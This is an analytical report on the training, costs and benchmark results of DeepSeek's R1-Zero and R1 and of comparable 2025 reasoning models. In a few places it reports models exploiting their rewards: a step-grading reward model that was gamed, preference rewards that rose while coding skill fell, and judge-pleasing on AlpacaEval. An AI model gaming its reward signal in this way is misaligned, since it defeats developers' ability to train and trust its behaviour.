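On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. DeepSeek calculated pass@1 by averaging accuracy over 64 answers to each problem, so luck in a single attempt has little effect on the score, though the test has only 30 problems. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy rose most on the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%. On the three easiest levels, it quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there.

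For the first 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit to 65,536, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. Some of the increase in score may have required no new skill, because the higher limit let the model finish correct answers that would previously have been cut off. DeepSeek did not also complete the run with the old limit, so the effect of the higher limit can't be separated from that of the extra training.

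The January version of the paper reported a lower final score for R1-Zero, 71.0%, but the same 86.7% with voting. Epoch AI inferred from that version's charts that the run had lasted about 8,000 steps, ending just before the limit changed. The last 2,400 steps may therefore account for the additional seven points. However, DeepSeek does not explain the revision, and R1-Zero's Codeforces rating is 1,444 in both versions, so the newer paper may mix old and new measurements.

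During training, R1-Zero also increasingly wrote as if it were checking itself. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" in the model's answers and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. These counts don't show whether training created the habit or made an existing one more frequent, a question that later experiments address.

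The same method did not work on every base. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves instead of using the extra length. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with bases of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights. Even then, the 32-billion-weight base, a Qwen2.5 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps, far below R1-Zero. The strength of V3-Base is thus part of the reason R1-Zero's training was so cheap.

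### Eight days and $202,000

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's data-centre processor for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same machines, and producing its fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also gives figures for the base model in GPU-hours and assumes the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

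| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1-Zero and R1 together | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, and the whole R1 project took 5.5%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero after rounding its run to 100,000 GPU-hours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the whole project at about 5% and says post-training's share of compute has grown dramatically since.

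The gap is narrower in elapsed time. Pretraining V3 took just under two months on 2,048 GPUs, about six and a half times as long as training R1-Zero, which took about eight days on 512 GPUs. Together, these figures are the clearest evidence from the period that a large jump in mathematics did not require close to the time or compute of a new pretraining run.

Before DeepSeek published these figures, the best outside estimate was several times higher. Epoch AI calculated in early 2025 that training R1-Zero had taken $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of about $1 million. It later described this as about 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed the batch size, so Epoch used the one from DeepSeek's earlier work (1,024 questions with 64 answers each) and called this assumption the biggest uncertainty in its calculation.

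The real batch was 128 times smaller than Epoch had assumed. Allowing for the longer run, R1-Zero generated about a hundredth as many answers as in Epoch's estimate but used about a fifth as much GPU time, so each answer must have taken nearly 20 times as much GPU time as Epoch's figures implied. Answers longer than the 4,000-token average Epoch assumed would explain part of the difference, and low efficiency probably explains much of the rest. During pretraining, a GPU can process all the tokens of a text at once, but a model has to generate answers one token at a time, and a few very long answers can delay the whole batch. DeepSeek used a technique for predicting several tokens ahead to shorten that delay.

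R1-Zero's compute as a share of pretraining therefore depends on the unit. Using the published batch size in Epoch's formula and keeping the average length at 4,000 tokens gives about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 0.2% of V3's pretraining. Doubling the answer length would still leave it below 1%. The 3.8% figure better reflects what DeepSeek paid, because it includes the time GPUs spent working inefficiently. The smaller figure suggests that better engineering could have made the same run cheaper.

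Developing R1 from nothing cost more than any of these totals. The $294,000 excludes the base model, salaries and experiments. DeepSeek first tested its approach on a model of about 30 billion weights, and it abandoned two other ideas. One was a reward model that graded each step of the working, which the model in training learned to exploit. The other was a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, which worked poorly because a text has an enormous number of possible continuations. The cost of V3 also excludes earlier research. Epoch AI examined disclosures from three other AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of the compute spent on research and development. If DeepSeek resembles them, R1 cost at least twice the published figure.

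The run times also don't show how long the project took. V3's technical report, from December 2024, already mentions models in the R1 series, so DeepSeek was working on them before it released V3. The 25 days between the releases of V3 and R1 reflect DeepSeek's publication schedule, just as the 99 days between the announcements of o1 and o3 reflect OpenAI's.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero switched between Chinese and English mid-answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

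The first was a cold start, a small round of supervised fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero thousands of problems, sampled several answers to each and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. V3 then rewrote more answers using those examples as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on this material.

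DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores to make the output more readable.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write a much larger training set. It sampled several answers per problem and discarded the wrong ones, using V3 as a judge where a simple program could not compare an answer with the known solution. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them from V3's fine-tuning data. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples. They averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion,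 or 0.03% of the size of the pretraining data.

The final stage was reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Automatic checks still scored the reasoning problems, while reward models trained on ranked responses scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

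DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table, LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge which answer is better.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After 800,000 examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
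| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 17.1% | 23.2% | 30.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| IFEval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The extra stages added little to mathematical performance. R1 scored only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on AIME, and with voting both models scored 86.7%. R1 was 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond, and it scored 78.8% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The extra stages did improve readability, instruction following and programming.

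The cold-start model was V3-Base fine-tuned on a few thousand examples derived from R1-Zero. It reached 59.0% on AIME without any reinforcement learning of its own, which means that much of what R1-Zero had learned could pass to another copy of the base as text. Fine-tuning V3-Base on the larger set of 800,000 examples gave 78.1%, higher than the score of the model that had generated the reasoning examples. The Qwen2.5 model that reached 47.0% through its own reinforcement learning reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on the same 800,000 examples. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation. Self-generated data like this is relevant to whether models could improve one another in a loop, but here people chose the problems, edited the first examples and designed every stage.

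Two of the gains in the last stage call for some caution. AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points, but that stage trained the model to satisfy a judge, and AlpacaEval is also scored by a judge, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to please judges. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points while the score on hard LiveCodeBench problems barely moved. DeepSeek estimated the rating from only ten contests in the site's second division, so a few problems could have a large effect on it.

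### Why software engineering improved less

V3 and R1 share a base, so the differences between their scores show where the new training helped. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 79.8%, a gain of 40.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test based on real bug reports, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 49.2%, a gain of 7.2 points.

R1 improved on V3 in other programming benchmarks, with its Codeforces rating rising from 1,134 to 2,029 and its LiveCodeBench score from 36.2% to 65.9%. DeepSeek attributes the weak result on SWE-bench to not having applied reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale, because the tasks take a long time to evaluate and slow training down. A contest program can be checked quickly against some test inputs, whereas checking a repair to a large project may require running the project's whole test suite. R1's training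 included bug fixes from real projects, but few compared with the other problems. DeepSeek expected the next version to do better with more data of this kind.

The explanation is plausible and fits the requirement that answers be quick to check. But DeepSeek did not test it by training a version with more software tasks, and the stage results leave some doubt. After 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero scored only 1.2 points above V3 on SWE-bench, which suggests that skill gained on mathematics and contest problems transferred poorly to large code projects, at least without training on such projects.

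R1 also did worse than V3 on some tests. It scored 83.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with V3's 86.1%. On a test of short factual questions in Chinese, it scored 63.7%, down from V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes this drop to safety training that made the model refuse some questions, and says R1 would have scored above 70% without it.

### What the base had already seen

DeepSeek states that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek also reports in the R1 paper that the pretraining data held a great deal of mathematics and code, including a significant amount of written reasoning, and that this enabled the base to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement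 learning to select from.

This weakens any claim that R1-Zero discovered its methods from nothing, but it does not show that DeepSeek copied o1. V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so if the date is right, the OpenAI answers on those pages came from older models without o1's kind of training. DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that had ordinary post-training. The gain is much smaller than R1-Zero's, but it shows that the method can work on a base that cannot have been trained on answers from a publicly released reasoning model. It also qualifies DeepSeek's finding that small models do not benefit, since this one did, though it had already been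 trained specifically for mathematics.

V3 is also an awkward baseline because, according to the V3 report, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into it from an R1-series model during post-training. V3's 39.2% on AIME therefore already includes some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, and the 40.6-point gap between V3 and R1 probably understates the effect of R1's training. Measuring from the 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's run may overstate the effect. That score comes from a raw base model that had not been trained to answer questions, and some of the early gain may have come from learning to do that. V3-Base with ordinary post-training and no distillation from a reasoning model would probably have scored between 15.6% and 39.2%. On that assumption, reinforcement learning and the longer answers that came with it added between 39 and 62 points to R1-Zero's score.

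The distillation does not affect R1-Zero, since DeepSeek applied it to V3, not V3-Base. R1 is less isolated from it because DeepSeek used V3 to rewrite R1's cold-start examples, judge some of its training answers and supply part of its general data. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a fixed base, though R1 better shows what a company can build from one.

### Decontamination and newer tests

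The gains would mean less if the models had seen the test questions. To prevent this, DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This eliminated about six million pretraining texts in mathematics alone. For post-training, DeepSeek took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023.

DeepSeek acknowledges that this kind of filter catches copies but misses paraphrases, and warns that tests published before 2024 may be contaminated. AIME 2024 is also at risk, because reworded discussions of its problems could have passed the filter. It took place early that year, months before the base model's July cutoff. The base model's low starting score makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, but reinforcement learning could still have brought out partly memorised solutions.

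AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1's weights. R1 averaged 11.3 of 15 questions, or 75%, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for V3. R1's score was about 5 points lower than on AIME 2024, while V3's fell from 39% to 22%. If R1's advantage had come from leaked problems, one would expect the gap between the two models to shrink, but it grew from 41 points to 53. V3's larger drop could mean that the newer questions were harder or that V3 had benefited more from contamination, and with so few questions, some of it may be chance.

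R1 also scored 143.7 out of 150 on the November 2024 AMC 12, an easier competition that qualifies students for the AIME, while V3 scored 98.3. R1's combined index from the two competitions was 256.7, which would have qualified a student for the United States national olympiad, where the threshold was 251.5.

DeepSeek's largest collection of recent problems has 366 questions from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. R1 did relatively well in number theory and algebra and worse in geometry and combinatorics. This comparison covers far more problems than AIME, but it is weaker evidence. Some of the competitions may predate the July cutoff, and because GPT-4o has a different base, the gap does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, whereas the comparison with V3 does.

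## Other 2025 models trained with reinforcement learning on existing bases

By mid-2025, several other developers had published similar runs on other base models, and most of them also got large gains in competition mathematics. This is important because DeepSeek's result would matter less if it depended on something specific to V3-Base or to DeepSeek's engineering.

The best replications used no reasoning examples from a stronger model. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral trained Magistral Medium from an existing chat model, Mistral Medium 3. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describe runs that started from Qwen2.5-32B, the Alibaba base model DeepSeek had used for its own smaller experiment. Two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's k1.5 (Du, Gao and colleagues, *Kimi k1.5*, 2025) and MiniMax's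 M1 (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025), are harder to interpret because their developers did a good deal of other training first.

| Model | Starting point | Training before RL | RL compute and time | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 101,000 GPU-hours, 8 days | 15.6% → 77.9% |
| Magistral Medium | Mistral Medium 3 | Ordinary chat post-training | No figure | 26.8% → 73.6% |
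| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | None | About half of DeepSeek's steps on this base | Near 0% → 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | None | 1,200 steps | No starting figure → 48.1% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot's own base | Mid-training, then two kinds of fine-tuning | No figure | No starting figure → 77.5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax-Text-01 | 7.5 trillion more tokens, then fine-tuning on long reasoning | About 267,000 GPU-hours, 3 weeks | 68% → 80% during training; 86.0% for the final model |

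### Magistral Medium

Mistral's run has a cleaner baseline than DeepSeek's because Mistral Medium 3 could already answer questions, unlike V3-Base, and according to Mistral had no reasoning distilled from earlier models, unlike V3. Its AIME 2024 score still rose by 46.8 points, compared with 40.6 between V3 and R1. With a vote among 64 answers, the score rose from 43.4% to 90.0%.

Mistral used GRPO with several changes. It dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, since the model drifted far anyway and the copy used compute. It raised the length at which answers began to lose reward from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. It also made the problems harder as the model improved. The gain therefore includes the effect of much longer answers. In a separate analysis of a smaller model, Mistral found that reward rose roughly with the logarithm of answer length.

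Mistral trained an extra model to help choose the mathematics problems for its final reinforcement learning run. It began with about 700,000 problems and removed those that a program could not check. Its older Mistral Large 2 then attempted each remaining problem 16 times, and Mistral kept those that the model solved sometimes but not too often. Mistral used these problems to train a model with 24 billion weights, which it used only to grade the original collection again. The second pass recovered hard problems that Mistral Large 2 had failed to solve, and left 38,000 problems for the final run. The first round of reinforcement learning thus improved the training data for the second, although people designed both rounds.

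### Two runs on Qwen2.5-32B

The Qwen experiments apply different training methods to the same base model. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 from this model. The DAPO team got only 30% when it first tried plain GRPO, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. The team then added five changes, one after another.

| Change, in order of addition | What it does | AIME 2024 |
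|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off by the length limit instead of punishing them | 36% |
| Higher upper clip | Lets rare tokens become more probable faster | 38% |
| Gradual length penalty | Lowers the reward as an answer nears the limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces groups of answers that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

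Dynamic sampling raised accuracy the most. It replaces groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal and become more common as the model improves, so every batch stays full of useful problems. But the size of each contribution depends on the order in which the team added the changes, and differences of one or two points on a 30-question test mean little. The team also tracked AIME 2024 accuracy while developing the method, so some of the 20-point improvement may be specific to those questions.

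The higher clip gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. GRPO usually stops rewarding a token once its probability has grown by 20% relative to the model that generated it. A token at 90% can still rise almost to certainty, but one at 1% can only reach 1.2%. Words that begin a change of direction, such as "wait" or "however", often start with low probabilities. MiniMax found that in its model such tokens hit the limit after the first of 16 updates on a batch and contributed nothing to the other 15. Its alternative, CISPO, keeps every token in the calculation and limits how much weight each can have. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO team's problems, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half the steps.

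In the first half of 2025, researchers changed only the later training of one fixed base model, raising its result from 30% to 50% and then roughly halving the training needed to reach 50%. Estimates of what an old base can still yield have to allow for such improvements, and one disappointing run is weak evidence about the base itself.

Hu and colleagues simplified the method instead. They used the older PPO algorithm without a penalty for drift, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their 48.1% is about the same as DeepSeek's 47%, and they say they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but this overstates the reduction in computation. Each step used 128 problems with 64 answers per problem, so 1,200 steps produced about 9.8 million answers. If DeepSeek used the same batch as for R1-Zero, 512 answers, its run of about 10,000 steps produced only about 5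 million. PPO's second network also adds computation. DAPO's claim to have halved the steps is a more accurate measure of the reduction, because each of its updates also used 512 answers, though the team had to generate additional answers that it threw away.

The measured gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 74.4%, 19.3 points above the raw Qwen base's 55.1%. But it scored only 5.2 points above Alibaba's own chat version of the same base, which had ordinary post-training and scored 69.2%. DAPO's rise from "near 0%" is also measured from a raw base, so it similarly overstates the gain over ordinary post-training.

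### When other training comes first

MiniMax reports that renting 512 H800 GPUs for its three-week reinforcement learning run cost $534,700. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 267,000 GPU-hours, more than two and a half times as many as training R1-Zero took.

The figure leaves out a larger, earlier stage of training. M1 started from an existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, rather than from random weights, but MiniMax first trained that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, in a mixture that was 70% science, mathematics, code, books and reasoning. That is half as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 from scratch. M1 also uses more weights per token, 45.9 billion compared with V3's 37 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to tokens multiplied by active weights, so this stage took about 63% as much compute as V3's entire pretraining. At DeepSeek's efficiency,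 it would have needed about 1.7 million GPU-hours, more than six times as many as the reinforcement learning.

MiniMax then fine-tuned the model on long worked examples, and does not say who or what wrote them. The model scored about 68% on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning began. RLVR raised the score to 80%, but most of the improvement from an ordinary chat model to a reasoning model came earlier.

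Kimi k1.5, which Moonshot published two days after R1's release, is even weaker evidence. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot put the model through a "cooldown" (a late stage of pretraining on selected data), ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on long chains of thought. Without a score from just before reinforcement learning, there is no way to tell how much each stage contributed to the final 77.5%. The 60.8% that Du and colleagues give for a version that writes short answers can't serve as the starting score, because Moonshot made that version partly from the long-reasoning model, so it already contains some of the gain. Kimi k1.5 does show that a second company using the same general approach as DeepSeek had a model at about R1's level in the same week.

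### A second round: R1-0528

All of these are first rounds of reinforcement learning. For AI progress without new pretraining, it matters more whether a second round on the same base adds as much as the first. The nearest public example is R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of R1, which reportedly kept the same base, V3-Base. It came out in late May 2025, about four months after the original. MiniMax published scores for both versions alongside those of its own model.

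| Test | R1, January | R1-0528 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 91.4% | +11.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% | +17.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 81.0% | +9.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to May 2025 | 55.9% | 73.1% | +17.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 57.6% | +8.4 |
| LongBench-v2 (long documents) | 58.3% | 52.1% | −6.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 27.8% | −2.3 |

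The second round removed at least as large a share of the remaining errors as the first. On AIME 2025, the first round removed 58% of V3's errors and the second removed 58% of R1's. The shares were 30% and 33% on GPQA Diamond, and 12% and 17% on SWE-bench Verified. The second round added fewer points on AIME 2025, 17.5 compared with about 41, but R1 had less room to improve. The first-round AIME figures use V3's score of 28.8% from Mistral's comparison. DeepSeek's own figures for V3 and R1, 22% and 75%, cover only 15 questions.

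That is encouraging for the idea of repeated rounds, but the two versions are hard to compare. The thinking limit doubled from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, so some of the improvement may come from longer answers. It is also unclear from the scores what else DeepSeek changed or how much compute the second round used. If it used about as much as the first, V3-Base still had plenty of room to improve, but ten times as much would suggest steeply diminishing returns. In either case, two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

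MiniMax's own second stage produced much smaller gains. After training M1 with answers of up to 40,000 tokens, the company used it to filter out problems that the model could already solve easily, then continued training while raising the limit in steps to 80,000. AIME 2024 rose from 83.3% to 86.0% and SWE-bench Verified from 55.6% to 56.0%, while one of two tests of customer-service tool use fell from 67.8% to 63.5%. Late in training at each length, the ends of long answers became garbled. MiniMax's engineers traced this to wrong answers growing longer faster than right ones, and changed the algorithm to compensate.

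### Models that learned from another model's reasoning

Some reasoning models appear to have taken very little compute to train from their bases. Nvidia built the family described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) from Meta's Llama 3 models. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for the largest, Ultra, took about 140,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For Microsoft's model in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute.

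Both percentages understate the work behind each model's reasoning ability, because both companies first fine-tuned on solutions written by existing reasoning models. Nvidia used solutions from R1, and Microsoft used solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. The percentages leave out the reinforcement learning that other companies had done to train those models, and the failed experiments before it. Nvidia also changed the Llama models by running an automated search for a faster architecture and doing further pretraining, so Ultra did not start from an unmodified base.

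Ultra's percentage is also misleading because its 140,000 GPU-hours are more than R1-Zero's 101,000, which came to 3.8% of V3's pretraining. Ultra's share is smaller only because Llama's pretraining was so much larger.

Mistral trained Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model, in three ways: fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's solutions, reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone scored 65.4% on AIME 2024, almost the same as the 65.8% from reinforcement learning alone. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on a small number of examples from a stronger model can even beat reinforcement learning on the same base.

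A developer with the best model in the world has no stronger model to copy, so it has to find successful solutions by trial and error. That is the expensive part, and its cost can't be inferred from the cost of Phi-4-reasoning. Low-cost distillation does show how quickly a gain can spread once one developer has it. The smaller model can also improve further after copying. In Mistral's third version, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the score from 65.4% to 70.7%, slightly below the teacher's 73.6%.

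### Base, domain and starting score

Magistral Medium is the best case for comparing gains across domains, because Mistral tested the same model on many tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Measuring gains as the share of errors removed makes it easier to compare tests with different starting scores.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
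| AIME 2024 | 26.8% | 73.6% | 46.8 | 64% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2% | 64.9% | 43.7 | 55% |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 29.1% | 59.4% | 30.3 | 43% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.0% | 94.3% | 3.3 | 37% |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 70.8% | 11.2 | 28% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9% | 47.1% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.4% | 9.0% | 4.6 | 5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.8% | 87.4% | 0.6 | 5% |

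The starting score explains some of the differences in points. MATH-500 rose only 3.3 points because the model already solved 91% of the problems, but that gain eliminated more than a third of its errors. The starting score does not explain why Humanity's Last Exam changed little, since the model had enormous room to improve there. Mistral trained on mathematics and contest programming, where the gains are largest. Many of the exam's expert questions require obscure facts, which training on mathematics is unlikely to teach.

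Mistral found that skills carried over between mathematics and code. In a 24-billion-parameter model, training on mathematics alone raised the LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and training on code alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 49.7%. Training directly on the tested domain still worked better, giving 42.7% on LiveCodeBench and 62.5% on AIME. However, mathematics and contest programming are fairly similar, and DeepSeek had seen much weaker transfer to large software projects. MiniMax included several thousand real repair tasks in its training, and M1 scored 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2% for the January R1. This fits DeepSeek's explanation that R1 had too little training on such tasks, but the two models have different bases and MiniMax gives no score from before the training.

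The base model mattered at least as much as the domain. Hu and colleagues applied one recipe to four sizes of Qwen2.5. After training, the models scored 1.0% on AIME 2024 with 0.5 billion weights, 3.5% with 1.5 billion, 17.9% with 7 billion and 48.1% with 32 billion. The two smallest scored 12.1% and 16.8% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they presumably often failed to give a usable answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since applied reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning to a model with a trillion weights.

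Size alone does not determine the outcome, however, since Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model reached 65.8% through reinforcement learning alone, well above both results on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Mistral's model had the advantage of earlier chat training and a longer answer limit, and Mistral used different problems, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The result is still evidence against DeepSeek's early impression that reinforcement learning works poorly on small models. The Qwen results are also weak evidence for general conclusions, because Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included some of the test problems.

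## What the gains equal in pretraining compute, and how much is longer thinking

Magistral Medium gained 47 points on AIME 2024 and 11 on GPQA, but these gains are hard to compare, and we can't tell from either what the same progress would have required by other means. Researchers therefore often convert a gain into the extra pretraining compute that would have produced it, called the compute-equivalent gain. By this measure, the first reasoning models performed roughly as well as their base models would have with ten times the pretraining compute, but much of that gain appeared only when they wrote far longer answers.

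### From a score to an amount of compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined the compute-equivalent gain, a measure for any improvement made after pretraining. If $C$ is the compute used to train a model without the improvement, and $C'$ is the compute that a model without it would need to match the improved model's score, the gain is $C'/C$. The definition assumes that developers train every model efficiently.

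Nobody trains the larger model just to find $C'$. Researchers estimate it instead:

1. Collect the scores and training compute of several models from one family, all without the improvement, and fit a curve through them. The curve is S-shaped, because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%.
2. Find the point on the curve where the score equals that of the improved model, and read off the compute.
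3. Divide by the compute of the base.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the fitted curve is

$$S(C) = \frac{1}{1 + 4^{-x}}, \qquad x = \log_{10}\frac{C}{10^{25}}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. The base model, trained with $10^{25}$ operations, scores 50%. A model trained with $10^{24}$ scores 20%, and one trained with $10^{26}$ scores 80%. After reinforcement learning the base scores 75%, or odds of three to one. Solving $4^x = 3$ gives $x = 0.79$, so $C' = 6.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is 6.2 times the base's compute.

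The result is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If tenfold compute only tripled the odds, the same 75% would give a gain of 10x. Small differences in score also change the result a lot near the top of the scale. On the original curve, a score of 95% gives 133x and 97% gives 322x. The calculation is also wrong if the base model doesn't lie on the curve. If the base model scored 60% where the curve predicts 50%, a factor of about two would be wrongly attributed to reinforcement learning.

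### About tenfold for the first reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models in August 2025. They fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT models and compared o1, at its high thinking setting, with GPT-4o. The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9x. They repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at its medium setting and o3, and on two mathematics tests, the hardest level of MATH and OTIS Mock AIME (an AIME-style practice exam). They also compared two of Anthropic's Claude models. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

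Ho and Berg think these reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their base models. On these tests, that extra training improved performance as much as perhaps a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. The larger multiples are partly hypothetical, because there may not be enough text in the world to pretrain a leading model several orders of magnitude bigger.

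The range is wide because the data are poor. Few models in each family have both a known training compute and scores on the same test. Ho and Berg could not fit a good curve for Qwen, Grok or DeepSeek, so the estimate leaves out the developer that disclosed its base model most clearly. For the reasoning models they did include, they had to guess the base model. They assume that o3 started from GPT-4o, but they call this the most speculative pairing, and it may well be wrong.

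Another error probably makes the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all their improvement to compute. It therefore overstates the benefit of pretraining compute, so matching a reasoning model seems to take less extra compute than it would. In the invented example, correcting a curve that was too steep raised the gain from 6.2x to 10x.

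The gain also varies by test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared matching reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks for which it had results for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, which corresponds to a gain of 1x, and most of the others improved by more than five points. The tests with little or no gain included GeoBench, in which models identify where a photograph was taken, and a creative writing test.

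Ho and Berg suspect that such tasks are harder to check automatically or depend on understanding images, and that companies have worked on them less. But reasoning models did better on another visual test and on a test with open-ended answers. The 10% is a share of published benchmarks, most of which have short, checkable answers, so the share of tasks that reasoning training does not help could be much larger in ordinary work.

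### Earlier methods with similar gains

Tenfold gains had been achieved before 2024. Davidson and colleagues had surveyed methods for improving finished models and found that most of them, on the tests where they helped, improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
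|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step working | Over 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20x on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10x | 2.5% | Unchanged |
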